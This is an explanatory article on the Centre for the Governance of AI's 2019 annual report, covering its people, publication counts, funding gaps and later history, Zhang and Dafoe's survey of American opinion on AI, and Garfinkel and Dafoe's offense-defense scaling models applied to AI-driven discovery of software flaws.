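# GovAI's 2019 Annual Report: What the Oxford Governance of AI Programme Did and What Came of It

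## What GovAI was in 2019 and what its report records

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2019 it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to work on big questions about humanity's future. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, directed GovAI. Its 2019 annual report consists of a short letter from Dafoe and a long list of the year's research, talks and new colleagues, with a few lines on plans for 2020.

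FHI took up governance fairly late. In the early years its researchers worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and on global catastrophes. AI became central after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The FHI researcher Anders Sandberg writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute's members then came to think even a full technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting safe systems built and deployed posed separate problems. For example, a laboratory can know how to make a system safe and still skip the work in order to beat a rival. Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on those problems, and it grew into FHI's largest team.

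Dafoe opened the 2019 letter by calling the governance of AI "the most important global issue of the coming decades". The year before, he had added that the issue was highly neglected. In 2019 he dropped that phrase and welcomed the field's rapid growth, and in 2020 he softened the main claim to "among the most important global issues". These claims rested on a forecast that AI would probably transform the world within decades. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel, who now runs the group, admits that this founding premise was speculative and calls the best AI systems of the group's early days "more or less toys".

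The Oxford group started in 2017 as the Governance of AI Program, following a forerunner at Yale that dates from 2016. GovAI announced in its 2018 report that it was now the "Center for the Governance of AI", and said the new name was meant to signal past and planned growth. It stayed inside FHI. Because of this history, later accounts differ about its age. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year on its history page, while Garfinkel counts ten years back to the Yale group in his letter.

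### People and papers

GovAI reported 7 core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators for 2019. It had reported 5 full-time researchers for 2018, and it reported 9 researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators for 2020, so the core grew by about two people a year. Most affiliates have jobs elsewhere, at a university, think tank or AI company.

They also make up much of the list of nine arrivals in 2019. Only Toby Shevlane came with the title of Researcher. Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot, who both already had work in the 2018 report, joined as DPhil scholars (a DPhil is Oxford's PhD). Hiski Haukkala joined as a policy expert, Ulrike Franke and Brian Tse as policy affiliates, and Carina Prunkl, Max Daniel and Andrew Trask as research affiliates. GovAI also launched a Fellowship to bring newcomers into the field. More than 250 people applied, and 5 came to Oxford that summer.

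Dafoe summed up the year's output as one major report, nine academic publications, four op-eds and the group's first doctoral thesis. The list below the letter does contain nine academic publications, but six of them are papers for a conference on AI, ethics and society held in February 2020. GovAI openly states this, and conference papers are a normal way to publish in computer science. Five of the six appear again in the 2020 list, one under a new title, among the 17 entries counted as that year's two major reports and 15 academic publications.

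The 2019 list also overlaps with the 2018 one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on attack and defense and Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" came out in journals in 2019, but GovAI had already listed both as manuscripts for 2018. That leaves two of the nine papers that appear only on the 2019 list: a paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp on whether to centralise international AI governance, and a book chapter on China by Jeffrey Ding, which covers much of the same material as his 2018 report. GovAI also counts the survey of American opinion twice, as the major report and, in condensed form, as one of the nine papers.

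Anyone who added up the three annual reports would count eight pieces of work twice (the eighth is a chapter on policy for superintelligent AI, listed for 2018 and again for 2020). There is nothing improper in listing a work again when it passes peer review or is accepted by a conference, but it means the totals are a rough guide to how busy the group was and show very little about how much new work it did in a given year.

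In other respects the headline understates GovAI's output. It leaves out two technical reports, one on AI standards and one on legal tools for agreements that must survive upheaval. There are also more than four short public pieces if one includes Baobao Zhang's report for the Brookings Institution and her "op-ed from the future" in the *New York Times*. GovAI was right to list six publications by affiliates separately, because one of them is OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2. It is on the list because one of its seven authors, Miles Brundage, was a GovAI affiliate.

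### Talks, testimony and influence

In 2019, Dafoe spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer spoke at the Vatican and at a side event in Davos. Several colleagues gave talks at the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In Oxford, GovAI hosted public lectures, including one by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and one by the DeepMind researchers Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac. Danzig and Isaac are now affiliates, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

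Two items in the list involved the US government. In one, Cihon led a joint submission on AI standards with research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in response to a federal request for information. GovAI does not report what officials did with the submission.

The other is testimony on Chinese AI by Ding and Helen Toner, which GovAI loosely lists as testimony "to the US Congress". The title page of *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) shows that they testified on June 7 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, not a committee of senators or representatives. The commission met in a Senate office building, and Ding accurately describes it on his website as a congressional commission. Toner appeared as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for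 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In its notice of the hearing, CSET also claimed all three witnesses on the ninety-minute panel, Toner, Ding and Elsa Kania, as its people.

Ding's testimony to the commission was out of step with the mood in Washington. He broke the vague idea of a country's "AI capabilities" into three comparisons, covering scientific inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry from foundations such as hardware to finished applications, and subfields such as computer vision and language processing. According to CSET's copy of the testimony, he concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology. He thought the US led in the foundations, while China was relatively successful at putting business applications to use. A month later he made a similar case in an interview with *Fortune*. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*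 (Vanian, 2019) reported that Ding thought people exaggerated China's prowess. Ding's account ran against talk of an AI arms race like the Cold War.

GovAI offers no specific evidence that Ding's testimony influenced the commission, such as a recommendation taken from it or an official who said that it changed a decision. The commission's annual report came out that November, and TechNode (2019) quoted its warning that Chinese work on AI "could undermine US economic leadership" and give China an asymmetrical advantage in war, which was not Ding's emphasis. TechNode's summary also describes China as short of talent compared with the United States and dependent on an inferior chip industry. This fits Ding's analysis well, but the commissioners could have learned it from many other people.

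The rest of Ding's work shows the same gap between reach and effect. His weekly newsletter, ChinAI, translates Chinese writing on AI. It had more than 4,000 subscribers at the time of the hearing, according to his biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. GovAI's annual report put the number at over 6,000, and Ding now puts it above 17,000. These figures are good evidence that people wanted to read the newsletter, but they don't show what readers did afterwards. GovAI's staff were well aware of this difficulty, and the 2019 list of talks includes one by Jade Leung titled "How Can We See the Impact of AI Strategy Research?"

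### Money and missing measures

The 2019 report has no budget. Dafoe thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and "especially" the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, but gave no amounts. A year earlier GovAI had reported $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a $250,000 grant that it shared with Baobao Zhang, and £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy money went to FHI as a whole, so even then an outsider could not tell what GovAI cost to run.

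GovAI also did not compare its results with goals, and could hardly have done so, since the 2018 report contains general hopes for growth but no targets. The 2019 report does not describe failed projects or work that the group decided to drop. Its only signs of impact are press mentions, newsletter subscribers and the number of Fellowship applicants.

Under Garfinkel's name, GovAI mentions "a number of internal documents", many of which it shared with Open Philanthropy, its biggest funder. This suggests that the public list was never the main way GovAI accounted for the money.

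A writer who goes by the name of Larks tried to judge FHI from the outside, as part of a yearly review of AI safety organisations for prospective donors. Larks read each group's output for the year, judged it against the group's budget, and compared its reserves with its planned spending to see how urgently it needed money. For 2019 Larks had spending figures for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that does mathematical work on AI safety ($6 million), and for a centre at Berkeley that works on similar problems ($2 million), but FHI did not answer Larks's emails. After the following year's review, FHI replied that it could not share the financial information but would still appreciate donations. Larks thought highly of FHI's research and suspected that talent limited it more than money did. But the review was meant to compare output with spending, and without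 FHI's figures Larks could not do that for FHI, let alone for GovAI within it.

Sandberg has since reported that Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and the £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring. Larks was right that money was not the constraint, but permission to hire seems to have mattered at least as much as the supply of good people.

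GovAI announced the 2019 report on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many of its most likely readers use, and asked for questions and thoughts. A saved copy of the post has no comments.

### From Oxford to independence

GovAI's brief plans for 2020 were to run a spring and a summer cohort of Fellows, work with PhD researchers, particularly at Oxford, and hire more people. It later reported one further round of the Fellowship in 2020, with 7 Fellows. It did not explain why there was only one round, though the pandemic may have been the reason. It repeated the plan for PhD researchers almost word for word for 2021, without saying how the work had gone.

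Hiring went better. Two political scientists who had visited in 2019, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, returned as visiting senior research fellows, and Eoghan Stafford came as a visiting researcher. These appointments match a $450,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The money went through an outside nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the same year, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring.

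There are two accounts of why GovAI left Oxford in 2021. The announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, attributes the move to Dafoe taking a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university would not allow him to hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. Sandberg writes that the group left to escape the faculty's bureaucracy. Getting a small grant into FHI's account once took reading and writing 308 emails after everyone had approved it. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the announcement also mentions that GovAI had already thought about setting up a nonprofit, partly for the lighter administration, so Dafoe's job probably settled a question that was already open.

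In the same announcement, GovAI kept Dafoe on as co-leader. A commenter questioned how a group led by a DeepMind employee could study regulation freely, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and rules for AI companies can move Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that people would recuse themselves where they had a clear conflict and that industry would not hold a majority on the board. It added that most of its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. That describes the 2019 output fairly, but it is a weak answer to the objection because the group was moving towards concrete advice. Dafoe stayed on the advisory board until 2024, when a formal board of directors replaced it and he left, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Ding joined the new board, where Toner already had a seat.

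In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024.

Several people who were at GovAI in 2019 went on to senior posts in AI governance. Dafoe is now a senior director at Google DeepMind, in charge of frontier strategy and governance. Garfinkel, a new DPhil scholar in 2019, is GovAI's executive director. Markus Anderljung, the contact for job enquiries in the 2019 report, later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and is a principal researcher at GovAI. Leung left in 2020 and worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models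 for dangerous abilities, and from August 2025 she also advised the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* says her job includes preparing the country for "the impacts of transformative AI". In 2019 it was mostly groups like GovAI that used that term, which means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2026 the UK government announced that responsibility for the institute would move to a new office under the Prime Minister, and Leung is now its vice chair.

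These careers are the most visible trace of the 2019 team, but nobody can say where its members would have ended up without GovAI. It picked people who were likely to do well anyway, in a field that was about to grow enormously.

### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

The Fellowship has changed most in scale. In the table, the number of applications for 2020 is calculated from the acceptance rate GovAI gave, and the number of Fellows for 2023 from the growth GovAI reported a year later.

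| Year | Applications | Fellows | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 250 | 5 | about 2% |
| 2020 | about 140 | 7 | about 5% |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | about 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | about 0.4% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | about 0.5% |

Some of that rise, from 670 to 9,700 in one year, is surely due to GovAI's reputation, but at least as much of it reflects public interest in AI. GovAI also reported for 2025 that about 60% of former Fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. The 2019 report has no equivalent figure. The 60% would be more informative alongside the same figure for applicants who narrowly missed a place. The year before, GovAI had asked former Fellows to estimate the programme's effect, and on average they said it had sped up their careers by a year and raised their impact by half. People are not good at judging such effects, especially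 for a programme they enjoyed.

The newer reports also include financial figures and goals, which the 2019 report lacks. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy, formerly its main funder, still backs it under the name Coefficient Giving, and listed grants to GovAI totalling about $13 million from 2020 to February 2025. For 2025 GovAI planned to host more than 60 Fellows, start a fellowship in Washington and move its British office from Oxford to London, and it did all three. (The 2025 report gives the number of Fellows as 81 in one place and 74 in Garfinkel's letter.) GovAI also planned a Senior Visiting Fellowship for 2025 but does not mention it again, so its reports still leave out what did not happen.

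The research has moved closer to decisions that companies and governments are making now. For example, Luca Righetti's 2025 report on bioterrorism turns the results of tests on AI models into an estimate of risk. Righetti estimates that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Righetti and the outside reviewers all accept that the uncertainty is very wide, but the estimate is specific enough for a regulator to dispute. Other staff advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out what level of risk a company will accept and how it will stay below it.

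GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff. For 2026 it planned to host about 100 Fellows, grow the research team by 25 to 50% and open an office in Washington. In November 2026 its team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates or the board.

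## The survey of American opinion on AI

GovAI's one major report of 2019 was a survey of American opinion on AI. Baobao Zhang, then a PhD candidate at Yale and a GovAI affiliate, ran it with Dafoe. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that technologists and policymakers were discussing AI with little input from the public, and that this would change, since voters had already shaped policy on immigration and trade. They wanted a broad first look and called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

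The polling company YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people from its panel, whose members have agreed to answer surveys, and kept the 2,000 who best matched a random sample of American adults on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. The matching and weighting make the sample resemble the country on those traits, but they can't correct for other ways in which people who fill in online surveys are unusual, which could well matter in a survey about technology.

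To cover many topics in a short survey (half the respondents finished within 13 minutes), Zhang and Dafoe showed each person only part of the material. Each respondent rated 5 randomly chosen governance challenges from a list of 13, 5 of 15 organisations as developers of AI, and 5 from a slightly different list of 15 as managers of it. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all of the analysis in advance, which stops researchers from searching the data for a striking result and then presenting it as what they were looking for.

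### Support, caution and trust

After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The rest were neutral (28%) or did not know (10%). Support was much higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). The explanation probably increased support. It came with five examples of what AI does, from a list of 14 that included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer, but not weapons or fake videos.

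A much larger share, 82%, agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Zhang and Dafoe took this statement from a 2017 European survey, in which 88% agreed. They randomly showed each respondent one of three versions, about AI, robots or both. Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for the other two, a difference that could be due to chance, so the word "robots" did not make people noticeably more cautious. The result is of little use to policymakers, because it is hard to disagree that a powerful technology needs careful management.

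The ratings of the 13 governance challenges have a similar problem. Respondents scored the importance of each from 0 to 3, and every average fell between 2.47 and 2.62. Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest when Zhang and Dafoe also considered how likely respondents thought each problem was. These were also the problems most in the news at the time.

The failure of critical AI systems, which the survey described as accidents that could kill 10% or more of all humans, ranked at the bottom in importance. Respondents thought it slightly less important than AI that goes against its users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe found this odd and suggested that people had rated the catastrophe lower because they thought it unlikely. That only partly fits their data, because respondents on average gave this problem a 55% chance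 of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years. It seems more likely that many people skimmed the description and rated the general topic.

Many respondents also had only a vague idea of what AI was. Zhang and Dafoe showed some of them ten products and technologies, all of which use AI or machine learning, and asked which ones use AI. Of these respondents, 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. Some of this was inattention, since 38% did not tick "social robots" when the question was about robotics. People can have sensible views about a technology they don't recognise, but such views are rarely firm, and a different prompt might have produced different ones.

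University researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop AI in the public interest, with 50% and 49% of people having at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Neither was on the list of possible managers of AI, where 41% had confidence in tech companies and only 26% in the federal government. Facebook came last on both lists. The survey took place about a month after Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, announced that it was shutting down. The timing can't fully explain Facebook's result, because *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), the conference paper from the same survey, reports that Facebook had also done badly in a pilot in July 2017, before the scandal.

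The paper's main new finding is that people's trust in these organisations did not predict whether they supported developing AI. This surprised Zhang and Dafoe, because people who trust scientists and regulators tend to be more accepting of genetically modified food, and researchers have found a similar pattern for nanotechnology. They had not registered this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The analysis also compares companies, governments and international bodies with a reference group of universities and nonprofits. A result near zero might therefore mean only that trust in companies matters no more than trust in universities, which is a weaker claim than saying trust does not matter.

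### Messages about an arms race with China

The most ambitious experiment tested whether a short text could change people's minds about military AI. Everyone read that the US and China were investing billions in AI for uses such as autonomous weapons and propaganda. A quarter of respondents read nothing more, and the others got one of three additional messages:

- **Nationalism:** the US should invest much more to stay ahead of China.
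- **War risks:** a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, with a quotation from Elon Musk about a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning about accidents, but with quotations from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also thought AI could do good for the world.

Respondents then said how strongly they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Overall, they leaned towards agreeing with both, and most did not treat the two as alternatives.

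Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. Of the people who read it, 46% agreed with investing more and 20% disagreed, compared with 49% and 14% of those who read no message. Zhang and Dafoe write that the message reduced agreement by 27%. This appears to be the relative fall in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The figure is misleading because it depends on where the scale has its zero. In their summary, they rightly call the effect slight.

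The one significant result may be due to chance, since three messages and two questions make six comparisons. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no detectable effect. Perhaps Musk's quotation caused the effect, but the result would need to be replicated before it could justify a campaign.

In a simpler experiment, half the respondents rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. American research was rated "above average" or "best in the world" by 46%, and Chinese research by 53%. Ding argued against this inflated view of China in his testimony a year later.

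### Three divisive applications

In December 2019 Zhang used the survey in a report for Brookings, *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*. Zhang started from the 84% who wanted AI carefully managed, and argued that people stop agreeing once they have to decide on a particular use.

Police use of facial recognition had majority support, with 56% of adults trusting the police to use it responsibly, but support was lower among young people, Black Americans and Democrats. Zhang concluded that federal rules were unlikely but that local ones were possible where opposition was strong. San Francisco and a few other cities had already banned police use. Opinion on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media split by party, and legislation had stalled. Democrats worried about manipulation and privacy, and Republicans about censorship of conservatives. Among Republicans, 54% thought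 it very likely that platforms censor political views, compared with 20% of Democrats.

The third case was weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, which a slim majority of Americans opposed. Zhang thought campaigners might achieve more by winning over machine learning researchers, who build the key components, and pointed to the protests by Google engineers that led the company to drop a Pentagon contract. This reading is sensible, but slightly at odds with the survey's premise that the general public would come to shape AI policy.

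### Opinion since 2018

Zhang and Dafoe planned larger surveys, including in Europe and China. In their review of polls, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025), Dreksler, Clare and colleagues write that they know of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Two of them work at GovAI, so the 2018 survey evidently did not grow into such a tracker. They also warn that small changes in question wording can produce very different answers.

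The best recent figures come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It used a panel recruited by random sampling, which is better than YouGov's method for estimating national opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives further results from the same poll. The table sets the 2018 answers beside the closest later ones, though the question wording differs in every pair.

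| Subject | 2018 survey | Closest later result |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | 41% support, 22% oppose | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly (2026, AP-NORC) |
| Oversight | 82% say AI or robots need careful management | About 80% say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (2026, Ortutay and Sanders) |
| Jobs | 27% agree that AI and automation will create more jobs than they eliminate, 49% disagree | 53% expect AI to increase unemployment (2023, Dreksler and colleagues) |
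| Tech companies | 41% have confidence in them to manage AI | 82% of voters say tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves (2023, Dreksler and colleagues) |

Someone can favour developing AI and still want it to go more slowly, so the first row doesn't necessarily show a collapse in support. Questions that pollsters repeated give firmer evidence that people have become more worried. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The share who worried about automation of their own type of work rose from 23% in 2021 to 31% in early 2025.

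People also seem to distinguish more between issues. In 2018 they rated nearly everything as important. In 2026 about 80% gave high priority to human control, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Part of the reason is surely that the 2018 list contained only problems, while the 2026 list also included goals.

Democrats and Republicans may have switched positions on AI since 2018. That year, Democrats were more supportive of AI than Republicans, even after Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for age, education and income. In 2026, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. One plausible reason for the change is that the Republican president opposes slowing AI down. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

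### The 2028 forecast

Zhang and Dafoe also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

Zhang and Dafoe recorded the answers in seven bands and counted each band as its midpoint, so an answer of 40–60% became 50%. They counted the 13% of people who said they did not know as the average of everyone else, which was 54%. The median of all 2,000 responses falls in this group, which is why it is 54% even though no band has that midpoint. Among people who did answer, the median is in the 40–60% band, so "about even odds" is a fair summary.

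That band was also the middle option, which may have led some respondents to choose it. In another question, people's answers implied that about eight out of 15 global disasters would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had favoured the middle of the scale, and they advised against taking the numbers literally. The same advice should apply to the 2028 forecast.

More respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (about 27%), and 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Yet respondents ranked harm from AI near the bottom of the 15 global risks for both likelihood and impact. Zhang and Dafoe suggest they may have expected the harm to come later than the ten years that question covered. They may also not have had a settled view.

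The public's forecast looked rash in 2018. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave a combined 50% chance by 2061, although under a stricter definition that required machines to beat all humans. The public's forecast looks much less rash now. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is roughly the same probability as the public's, but for a far more demanding standard. However, the survey's definition covers almost every job, including physical work, and AI that outperforms the best lawyers and programmers may still be unable to do jobs such as roofing.

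Other specialists still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If the 2018 respondents turn out to be right about 2028, it will be hard to give them much credit, since most of those asked did not know that Google Search used AI.

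## Models and arguments about security and risk

Much of GovAI's other research from 2019 consists of simple mathematical models and conceptual arguments, with no new data. Many of them are about whether AI will make attacks easier. The most developed piece is Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attacking is relative to defending.

Scholars of war often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that this measure assumes the same ratio at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They thought the assumption was often false, and asked who benefits when both sides double their investment. The question matters for AI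 because cheap software lets attackers and defenders do far more of what they already do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main tool is a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected success from the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. Success might mean the area of territory captured or simply a win, and the investments might be in dollars or soldiers. Researchers can use the formula to see how the attacker fares as A and D grow but stay equal. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

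### Gaps in the line

In the invasion model, the defender does not know where along the border the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points. The defender has an advantage in any single battle, so the attacker needs perhaps twice as many troops to break through, and only so many troops can usefully fight at one point.

Suppose the border has 10 points, one unit is the most troops that fit at a point, and defenders can stop twice their own number. If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 units at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. With 3 units each, the attacker fills three points and gets 1.2 units through. But with 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

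Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early gains "gap exploitation", because larger forces let it take more advantage of thinly defended places. They call the later reversal "defensive saturation", because the defender eventually has enough troops to hold every point and surprise no longer helps the attacker much. A much more complex model from 1991, with several dozen parameters, shows the same pattern, which is some evidence that the simplifications don't cause it.

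OD-scaling depends on the defender being able to cover everything, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could do this against missiles. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, one missile gets through on average when 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, and ten get through when 100 face 100. Bigger arsenals on both sides would therefore help the attacker. Launching enough interceptors to form a wall probably wouldn't work, since they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought full coverage more plausible for a defensive swarm, though far from certain.

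### Searching for software flaws

The cyber model is about zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. A system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

**min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. With 10 flaws and an effort of 1 on each side, the attacker finds one flaw and there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed it, so the expected number is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 when both efforts are 5, falls back to 0.9 at 9, and reaches 0 at 10, when the defender has found every flaw.

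AI tools that make flaws easier to find act like an increase in effort by both attackers and defenders. The model therefore suggests that these tools will help attackers until they become good enough to help defenders. In the article, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect ambiguous. They sounded slightly more worried in a summary for a defense website, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). The summary also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that tools will eventually find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software.

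This argument rests on the assumption, among others, that the number of flaws is fixed, but programmers add new ones all the time, sometimes while fixing old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Better tools might not be enough if they also lead people to write much more software.

Another assumption is that the two sides search independently, so that one side finding a flaw doesn't affect how likely the other is to have it. The best evidence in 2019, though inconclusive, suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. AI could change this if everyone uses similar tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe say their appendix shows that more overlap in the flaws found favours the defender, and that neither overlap nor diminishing returns to effort undermines the basic mechanism. In the extreme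 case, two sides with the same tool and budget find the same flaws in the same order, and the attacker never gets a zero day. The early advantage for attackers would then disappear, so it matters a lot whether defenders have access to models as good as the attackers'.

The formula also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. The article does not calculate what happens if they fix only some. If they fix a constant share p, the defender's discoveries are multiplied by p. The table gives the expected number of flaws, out of 10, that an attacker can still use, including known flaws that nobody has fixed.

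| Effort on each side | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

When attacker and defender put in equal effort, the attacker's total of usable flaws peaks at an effort of N/(2p). It later declines only if p exceeds one half, because otherwise the attacker runs out of flaws to find at or before that point. Even when p is 0.8, the attacker ends up with two usable flaws. In practice defenders try to fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the flaws left at a given p should be less harmful than the table suggests. Still, the later decline in OD-scaling depends on defenders repairing flaws as well as finding them.

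### Finding and fixing in 2026

Many organisations are slow to make those repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the credit reporting company Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but missed one old web application, and attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans.

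Murphy and Stone think neglecting security has often made economic sense. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most badly defended firms could expect to be left alone. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, and these firms may spend more on security only after serious damage. The original model already implies that a defender who fails to respond will lose, but Murphy and Stone object, with good reason, that people use the offense-defense balance as if every firm would respond. Their main examples predate modern AI, so they are evidence of slow patching but not much evidence of how much AI will add to the problem.

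*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, which presents a rival set of models, also emphasizes repairs. In its models, better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of patches or attack code. The literature is far from settled. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

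By 2026 AI was finding software flaws in enormous numbers. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck, the AI company Anthropic alone had reported 37,966 findings by early November. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. These figures are weak evidence of whether attackers are gaining, because they leave out any zero days that attackers have found and kept secret, which are what the model is about.

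Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives companies and open-source developers access to a powerful model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger. VulnCheck critically reviewed that ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, as covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). About 4% were therefore fixed, but this share may not be a good estimate of p, so it doesn't establish that attackers will keep gaining.

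That would be a mistake, because the 4% is the share fixed so far in a growing queue, while p is the share that defenders eventually fix. Many reports were recent. VulnCheck counts nearly 12,000 findings added since September, with only 15 more fixes. The ledger also covers just one channel. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

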